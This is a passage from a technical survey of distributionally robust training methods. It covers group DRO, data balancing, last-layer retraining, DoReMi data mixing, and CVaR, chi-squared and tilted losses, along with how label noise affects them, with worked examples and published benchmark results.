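The adversary could simply make the learner train on whichever group is currently worst. Oren and colleagues had done something close to this with topics of text, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually:

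1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and compute the learner's loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight, and return to step 2.

With batches that contain several groups, all the weights can change at once. If $\eta$ is the adversary's step size, the update is

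$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. The update multiplies each weight by the exponential of its group's loss, 1.22 or 3.32, which gives 0.61 and 1.66. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses didn't change, the weight of the higher-loss group would rise to 0.88 and then 0.95 over the next two steps. If the learner made the two losses equal, the weights would stay at 0.27 and 0.73 until the losses differed again.

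Group DRO keeps sampling every group, so a group with a small weight can regain weight faster than a rarely chosen setting could in Khirodkar and Kitani's simulator. Their adversary learned only from its own draws, so it got little new information about settings it rarely chose. Group DRO's extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

Exponential weights are also the best choice for an adversary that gets a bonus for spreading its weights. Let the bonus be the entropy of the weights divided by a constant $\beta$, so that the adversary maximises

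$$\sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g q_g\log q_g$$

At the optimum, moving a little weight from one group to another can't raise the total. The derivative $L_g-(\log q_g+1)/\beta$ must therefore be the same for every group, which gives $q_g = e^{\beta L_g}/\sum_h e^{\beta L_h}$. When we put these weights back into the objective, the losses cancel and leave $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_g e^{\beta L_g}$. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times that term, so

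$$\max_g L_g\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_g e^{\beta L_g}\ \le\ \max_g L_g+\frac{\log m}{\beta}$$

The middle expression is a soft maximum with sharpness $\beta$, and its error is at most $\log m/\beta$, which is 0.14 for four groups and a sharpness of 10. Its gradient is the average of the groups' gradients under these weights, so a learner that trains on the weighted loss is lowering the soft maximum. If the learner did not change, $t$ updates from equal weights would produce a sharpness of $\eta t$, and the adversary would put more and more of its weight on the worst group. In real training the losses change, and the sum of a group's past losses replaces $tL_g$.

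Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges for losses that are convex in the parameters. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss, after $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest that any learner could achieve. If the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself stay below the limits $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

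Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over the whole run. It doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss isn't convex, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. In practice, people also keep a single network from some point in the run instead of the average. The theorem assumes fresh draws from each group, so when a run goes over the same 56 images hundreds of times, the guarantee could cover at most the training loss.

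### What regularisation changes

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and few of the men are. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model can use words such as "never" and "nobody" as a shortcut, because 76% of the pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs.

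| Dataset | Training examples in each group |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land 3,498; waterbirds on water 1,057; landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on land 56 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Without a negation word: entailment 67,376, neutral 66,630, contradiction 57,498. With one: contradiction 11,158, neutral 1,992, entailment 1,521 |

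They fine-tuned pretrained networks in several ways. In the table, each cell gives worst-group test accuracy for average-loss training and then for group DRO:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regularisation, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |
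| Best setting found by search | 63.7% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 88.9% | 66.4% / 77.7% |

With ordinary regularisation, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so every exponential came close to 1 and the weights stopped changing. By then the weights hardly mattered, because the losses were all near zero and so was any weighted average of them. On Waterbirds, group DRO was still 17 points ahead, perhaps because the weights had influenced the network early in training, before the losses approached zero.

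When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on Waterbirds to 10,000 times its usual value, the network could no longer fit every training example, which brought back the trade-off between groups. Average-loss training did worst on the rarest group, with an accuracy of 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 97.5% on the training data, and most of that carried over to test images.

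The early-stopping row exaggerates the adversary's advantage. The image networks in that row made only one pass over the data, after which average-loss training had hardly begun to learn the worst Waterbirds group and classified only 7.1% of its training images correctly. A fairer comparison uses each method's best penalty and stopping point, chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In that comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 28, 41 and 11 points higher, though its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

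Even a well-regularised network loses more accuracy between training and test on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big]$$

Here $n_g$ is the size of the group, and the designer tunes $C$ on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds on land, so when the adjusted losses are equal, the unadjusted training loss is 0.23 lower for the first group, which is the smaller one. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the model did worse on the large groups. On CelebA the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

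### Balancing without an adversary

Fixed weights can also make rare groups count for more, and they are easier to use. For convex losses they are sufficient in principle, because the minimax model always minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting. This can fail for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting selects a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points. In their experiments, sampling all groups equally often reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, worse than average-loss training.

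Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reran the comparison with 50 random combinations of settings for each method and five runs of each combination. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, in which the spurious attributes are mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "female". Besides equal sampling, they tried cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. The worst-group accuracies were:

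| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Better tuning removed most of group DRO's lead over average-loss training on the image datasets, shrinking it from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Among the methods that use group labels in training, the differences were within the error bars on every dataset except MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than 8 points ahead.

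Cutting every group to the same size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but training on them gave the best result in its column. Training was also about seven times faster than with group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points with the reduced datasets, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. A likely explanation comes from linear classifiers. If the data are separable, training without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin whatever positive weights the examples have, although removing examples can move that boundary.

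MultiNLI may be different because its shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features. Cutting the six groups to equal size throws away 96% of the data to remove a weak correlation. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the soft maximum lets group DRO penalise the shortcut without this loss of data.

An even simpler approach retrains only the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked what networks had learned from average-loss training. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on similar test images, but 93.7% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%. Both networks started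 from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues propose Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equally large groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Published figures for group DRO were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. The comparison isn't quite even, because DFR trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only to choose its settings, and the Waterbirds validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should train on it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient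 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Later comparisons don't always add independent evidence. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 87.6% for equal sampling. These numbers match those of Sagawa and colleagues and of Idrissi and colleagues, respectively, who tuned their models differently, so the gap is not reliable evidence that group DRO is better. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods under the same conditions, equal sampling was half a point ahead.

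WILDS should be a harder test, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which a real shift made ordinary training much less accurate. On one of these, CivilComments, group labels clearly help, but the adversary does no better than balancing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites WILDS among several benchmark suites on which average-loss training has sometimes matched or beaten specialised methods. Many of these suites test domains that are absent from the training data, and reweighting can't supply them.

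### Groups that nobody named

Group DRO controls only the average loss within each named group. A group of 10,000 examples can have a mean loss of 0.1 while 500 of its members have a mean loss of 2, if the rest have zero loss. The adversary uses only the group's mean, so it would not respond to the high loss on those 500. The guarantee also fails if the distribution within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that even an extended version of group DRO, which allows more than ordinary mixtures of the groups, still assumes that each group's distribution is fixed. New photographs of waterbirds on land, taken at night, would break that assumption even if the group proportions stayed the same.

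Imprecise groups can still work if they overlap with the right ones. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training with the same penalty. But lipstick closely tracks gender in these photographs, so the result gives little reason to expect protection against a shortcut unrelated to any named attribute.

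Defining groups by more attributes soon leaves some groups with too few images. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. If it splits the 56 waterbirds on land 95 to 5, the smaller group has about three images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this problem and two others: it is often unclear where the group labels should come from, and a handful of examples doesn't cover the variety within a group, however much weight they get.

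Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, group DRO's mean result over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Training on average loss and using group labels only for validation reached 73.5%. So a team that can label only a few examples should probably put them in the validation set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods advertised as needing no group labels in training used them to choose the final model.

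*FairDropout* (2025) covers the case with no group labels, where researchers choose models by accuracy on the worst class. Its method, a variant of dropout, matched or beat an adapted form of group DRO on all the benchmarks. On CelebA it reached 75.6%, but resampling the classes to equal size reached 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. An adversary can also work without group labels by weighting individual examples, as in conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the fraction of the data with the highest loss.

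Delzer and Bender made the conditions deliberately hard, with little data, a very strong spurious correlation and the same correlation in the validation set. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender co-developed. It alters an image until the network changes its answer, then a human expert or a reliable model judges whether the true label has changed too. If only the background has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This can supply examples for a group that has none, which reweighting can't do, but it needs a trustworthy labeller. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, not from the start of training, so their results may understate how well it works. They also found that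 the validation set had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably for any of the methods.

### Setting the mix of text for a language model

The same update can set the proportions of different texts in a language model's training data, and Prompt-GDRO later applied it to groups of prompts. In *DoReMi*, the groups are the 22 sources, or domains, of a text collection called the Pile. The procedure trains a small reference model in the ordinary way and then a second small model, the proxy, against an adversary that weights the domains. The adversary's reward for domain $i$ is the clipped excess loss

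$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{\text{tokens in } i}\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}}-\ell_{\text{ref}},\,0\}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) from that domain in the batch. With $k$ domains, step size $\eta=1$ and smoothing $c=0.001$, the weights follow

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow(1-c)\,\frac{\alpha_i e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_j e^{\eta\lambda_j}}+\frac{c}{k}$$

The last term keeps every weight above zero. The procedure then discards the proxy and trains a large model on text drawn in proportion to the average weights over the run. With two models of 280 million parameters, the shares changed drastically:

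| Domain | Default share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mix was 6.5 percentage points more accurate, on average over five language tasks, than one trained on the default mix. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, even those whose share had fallen. The suggested explanation is that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the text in between also improves predictions in the other domains. An adversary that used only the proxy's loss,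 and so preferred the hardest domains, didn't achieve the same gain.

DoReMi showed signs of fragility from the start. A proxy with 1 billion parameters did worse than ordinary training on every domain. It favoured a different collection of web text, and its weights helped the 8-billion-parameter model less than the smaller proxy's did. The results also depended on the baseline. The large gain was over the Pile's default shares, which its creators had set by judgement. On another dataset, with eight domains and a baseline that weighted them equally, one round of DoReMi did only about as well as the baseline. After a second round, with a reference model trained on the new mix, it matched proportions tuned on the test tasks.

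Equal shares have been hard to beat. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. Compared with equal shares, DoReMi's average perplexity was 0.2 to 0.4 points better in three cases and 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points worse in the other three. Chen and colleagues show that DoReMi's update relies on the implicit assumption that training on a domain lowers the loss only on that domain. This leaves out the transfer between domains that was supposed to explain DoReMi's success on the Pile. Their own method measures this transfer during training and beat equal shares in all six cases, though only by 0.27 points on average.

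*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of mixing text, including DoReMi with three reference mixes, on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax performed best, both when text was plentiful and when some sources had to be repeated. It makes the sources' shares as equal as possible while limiting how often the same text is repeated. An adversary that sets shares by loss alone has no such limit, and may assign a small source more training than its text can support.

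*HERMES* (2026) also found that DoReMi did worse than uniform mixing, this time with groups based on the content and form of documents. The suggested reason is that the adversary favoured clusters with unusual formatting, such as fragments of scanned text and code templates, which contributed little to the 16 test tasks. Using excess loss was supposed to prevent this, but the clipping may weaken that protection. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 above the reference on half the tokens and 0.5 below on the other half, the true excess averages zero, but it averages 0.25 after clipping. The adversary can therefore give more weight to text on which the two models disagree erratically, even if the proxy has nothing left to learn from it.

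*DataFlex* (2026) reports more favourable results for DoReMi, which improved overall perplexity compared with a fixed mix on collections of 6 and 30 billion tokens. DoReMi also did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its best score was 26%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Most of these studies judge a mix by average performance, whereas training against an adversary aims to improve the worst domain. *DoReMi* did report a clear improvement in worst-domain performance on the Pile.

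Developers also keep adding, removing and splitting sources while they build a model, so weights learned for one list of domains soon go out of date. *Olmix* (2026) reuses parts of the old mix when the list changes. Over five such changes, reuse matched a full recalculation with 74% less computation.

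## Weighting single examples by their loss

When the groups are unknown, an adversary can reweight individual training examples. It needs only each example's loss, so it can respond to weaknesses that a list of groups would miss. The designer has to limit how uneven the weights can become, because otherwise the adversary would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss.

### Three limits on the weights

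Suppose that $N$ training examples have losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$ and the adversary gives them weights $q_i$ that add up to 1. Average-loss training uses weights of $1/N$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at $1/(\alpha N)$. The adversary gains most by giving the full permitted weight to the highest losses, so the objective becomes the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two equivalent forms:

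$$\max_{q_i\le 1/(\alpha N)}\ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,\ell_i\ =\ \min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\}$$

Raising the threshold $\eta$ by a small amount increases the first term on the right by the same amount. It lowers the second term by that amount times the share of examples with loss above $\eta$, divided by $\alpha$. The two effects cancel when that share equals $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples from the rest. This dual form replaces the adversary with one extra number to learn, $\eta$.

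CVaR also limits the mean loss of groups that weren't specified in advance. If a group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, spreading the weight evenly over its members gives each at most $1/(\alpha N)$. The adversary could have chosen those weights, so the group's mean loss can't exceed the CVaR.

The chi-squared ball limits the total departure from equal weights instead of each weight separately:

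$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i-1)^2\ \le\ \rho$$

If $\rho$ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the adversary's best weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

$$q_i=\frac1N\Big(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Big)$$

The worst-case loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean of the example losses and $s$ is their standard deviation. Minimizing it therefore penalizes uneven losses as well as a high average.

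The third objective is the tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define as

$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\beta \ell_i}\Big)$$

The gradient of the tilted loss weights each example in proportion to $e^{\beta\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, much as group DRO weights groups. The tilted loss approaches the mean loss as $\beta$ goes to zero and the highest loss as $\beta$ grows. A negative $\beta$ gives the examples with the highest loss less weight.

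The table applies all three to a batch of five made-up losses, with $\alpha=0.4$, $\rho=0.4$ and $\beta=1$:

| Loss | Equal weights | CVaR | Chi-squared | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Weighted mean loss | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

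CVaR gives no weight to three of the examples and equal weight to the other two, while the other objectives give every example some weight. The three objectives also respond differently to an extreme loss. If the highest loss rose from 2.5 to 5, its weight would stay at 0.50 under CVaR, go from 0.54 to 0.55 under chi-squared, and rise to 0.96 under the tilted loss.

In practice, the adversary usually computes its weights within each random batch. This understates the worst case over the whole dataset, because a small batch may contain few of the hardest examples. Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for a batch of $n$ examples. In their experiments, the error was small for nearly all batches larger than ten, and training with batches of 50 to 5,000 took 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than training with the full dataset.

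### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

An adversary that can reweight single examples may not change which classifier is best. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for error rates when the uncertainty set is a divergence ball around the training data. When the loss is the error rate, each example's loss is 0 or 1, so the adversary just moves weight from right answers to wrong ones. How much it can move depends only on how many answers are wrong, so the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst cases are 100%.

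Under CVaR, the worst-case error is the ordinary error divided by $\alpha$, up to 100%. Models 1 and 2 from the background example err on 3.9% and 6.2% of the training data. With $\alpha=0.1$ their worst-case errors are 39% and 62%, so minimax training selects model 1, just as average-loss training does. Training against an adversary that had to reweight group B as a whole could have selected model 2, which does far better on that group.

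Classifiers normally train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as log loss, and Hu and colleagues have two results for that case. First, if the learner can represent any function and knows the true training distribution, at least one solution to the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. The second result allows finite data and a limited model class, but covers only models with a single numerical output. For these models, any point where robust training can stop is also a stopping point for average-loss training with a steeper loss, one that rises faster on badly fitted examples. The resulting classifier can differ from the ordinary one, but it is still fitted to the training distribution and is more sensitive to outliers.

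The argument doesn't apply to regression when training and testing use the same loss, because a steeper loss can then make the model more robust by that measure. It also fails if the adversary must give groups of examples the same weight. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and let an adversary shift the class proportions at test time. On the Adult dataset, the error under this shift was 30.4% both for average-loss training and for training against an adversary that weighted single examples. It was 19.1% when the training adversary weighted whole classes, though this raised the error without the shift from 15.3% to 18.7%. Weighting whole classes lowered the error under shift on seven of the eight datasets. Weighting single examples raised the error without the shift on all eight.

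Levy and colleagues likewise found that the benefit was mainly in log loss. They mixed 600 images of typed digits into 60,000 handwritten ones and trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network. Robust training cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% while barely worsening the average, but it improved worst-group accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, log loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy on those classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy dropped by about 1 point.

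### When the weights stop mattering

Once a network fits every training example, as in the group DRO experiments, the weights have little further effect. They might still influence which solution training reaches, because a network with more parameters than examples can fit them in many ways. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that under certain conditions training reaches the same solution whatever the weights.

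The reason is clearest for a linear model with squared loss. With learning rate $\gamma$, each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

Whatever the weights, the parameters move by some combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable from the starting point fits all the labels. For example, if the parameters start at $(0,0)$ and the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and label 2, they can only move along the diagonal. They therefore end at $(1,1)$, even though $(2,0)$ fits equally well. Giving the example a larger weight gets them to $(1,1)$ sooner but doesn't change where they end.

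Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. On any given input, the difference between the predictions after reweighted training and after average-loss training goes to zero as the width grows. This theorem requires a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive values. CVaR may not meet the second condition, because it gives most examples zero weight at each step and keeps changing which examples get weight. The result for linear models is more general, because it requires only that the training loss reach zero.

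A mild penalty on the parameters doesn't help much. If training still brings the loss below $\epsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network stay within a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those of the unpenalised, average-loss model. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this by training linear models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, without a penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different parameters but could no longer fit the data perfectly. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO did much better with strong regularisation.

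Stopping early also avoids the result, although Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which robust methods did little better than average-loss training even with early stopping. Another option is to change the starting point by pretraining, or to add data, since both affect where training ends. For linear classifiers, a loss that falls more slowly on well-fitted examples makes the final model depend on the weights. The theorems also don't cover a case that is common today, in which a large model passes over its data at most once and so never comes near zero training loss.

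### How wrong labels take over the worst fraction

When reweighting does influence the learner, it can give mislabeled examples too much weight, because they also have high losses. In a batch of 256 examples with $\alpha=0.05$, the worst fraction contains 12.8 examples, so 12 get full weight and a thirteenth gets partial weight. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the batch contains about five mislabeled examples. Once the learner has fitted most of the others, all five are likely to be among the thirteen, where they get 39% of the weight, compared with 2% in average-loss training.

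The wrong labels' share of the gradient can be larger still. For log loss with two classes, the gradient with respect to the model's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability given to the label. Suppose the learner gives each of the five wrong labels a probability of 5% and each of the eight correct ones 80%. The gradients are 0.95 and 0.2 in size, so the wrong labels supply about three quarters of the total, and the learner improves on this objective by memorising them.

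In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. With the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared training did worse than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one epoch (a pass over the data) to the next. The researchers then fitted an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them less accurate and unstable again, but harmed average-loss training only slightly. The label-flipping test is the cleaner evidence, because the removal step may have discarded hard but correct examples as well.

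### Discarding the highest losses

The remedy in *DORO* is to drop a fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch, the part with the highest losses, and apply CVaR or chi-squared weights to what is left. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the batch of 256 loses its five highest losses and the adversary works on the other 251. Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, repeating each experiment five or ten times. The worst-group accuracies were:

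| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR after discarding | Chi-squared | Chi-squared after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Discarding helped in every comparison, but the improvement was within the 95% confidence intervals on CivilComments and for chi-squared on CelebA. Discarding also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between epochs from 21.5 points to 16.8.

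Zhai and colleagues gave the adversary no group labels, but they used group labels in the validation set to choose $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and the final model. They say that choosing a model without such labels is very hard. On CelebA, the best values of $\alpha$ were far above the smallest group's share of the data, which is about 0.8%, so the CVaR guarantee didn't cover that group.

Their own guarantee is also weak at realistic noise levels. If the mean squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$ and every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of two numbers. One is three times the CVaR after discarding, and the other is

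$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this bound is $8.6\sigma$. But a group with share $\alpha$ can't have a mean loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or $4.5\sigma$, whatever the training method. The guarantee is tighter than this limit only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.55%, roughly a ninth of the smallest group's share.

A high loss can also mean either that the label is wrong or that the example is correct but rare. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so discarding the 2% of examples with the highest loss could remove all of them.

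The tilted loss with a negative $\beta$ gives high losses less weight without removing them. With $\beta=-1$, the hardest example in the earlier batch would get a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.67. Li and colleagues used $\beta=-2$ on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.8% with 40% noise and from 28.4% to 45.5% with 80% noise, but a model trained only on the clean examples reached 82.0% and 79.2%. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the same reversal with a divergence ball, choosing the weights that minimize the loss. Both methods protect against bad labels by no longer protecting against the worst case. Li and colleagues also pursue both aims together, using a negative tilt inside each group to suppress outliers and a positive tilt across groups to protect the worst one, but this again requires groups.

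More recently, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treated corruption of the training data separately from the shift that comes afterwards. An adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data with arbitrary examples, and the model must still do well on distributions near the clean one. Li et al. warn that divergence balls can amplify outliers even in methods designed to resist them, so they use a Wasserstein ball, in which the adversary moves examples instead of reweighting them. For linear predictors with a convex loss of bounded slope, the problem reduces to minimizing average loss plus a penalty on the parameters. Their algorithm estimates the gradient with methods from robust statistics, and its error bound is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. It is the first efficient method with a proven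 guarantee against both corruption and shift, but the guarantee doesn't cover deep networks.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) extends the two steps of trimming and reweighting to models of how long patients survive. The usual Cox loss compares each patient with others still at risk, so it doesn't split into a separate loss for each patient that an algorithm could sort. The method instead updates the weights using gradients.

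### Subtracting a reference model's loss

RHO-LOSS is the name that Mindermann and colleagues gave to their selection by excess loss, which held up well against wrong labels. Its score comes from asking which example would most improve predictions on held-out data. Let $D$ be the data used so far, $H$ the held-out data, and $(x,y)$ a candidate. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(H\mid D,(x,y))}{p(H\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,D,H)}{p(y\mid x,D)}$$

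where $p(H\mid\cdot)$ is the probability of the held-out labels given their inputs. The left side is how much the candidate helps with the held-out data. The right side is how much the held-out data help with the candidate, which equals the current model's loss on it minus the loss of a model that has also seen $H$. Held-out data don't make a wrong label any easier to predict, so its score is low. Suppose that the hardest example in the batch of five is mislabelled, and that a reference model has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.4. The excess losses are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the method selects the fourth example.

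Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the second model after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead train a small reference model once, using only held-out data. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from their most faithful version. A reference network with 21 times fewer parameters than the usual one still sped up training at least as much. If no extra data are available, two reference models can each train on half of the training set and score the other half.

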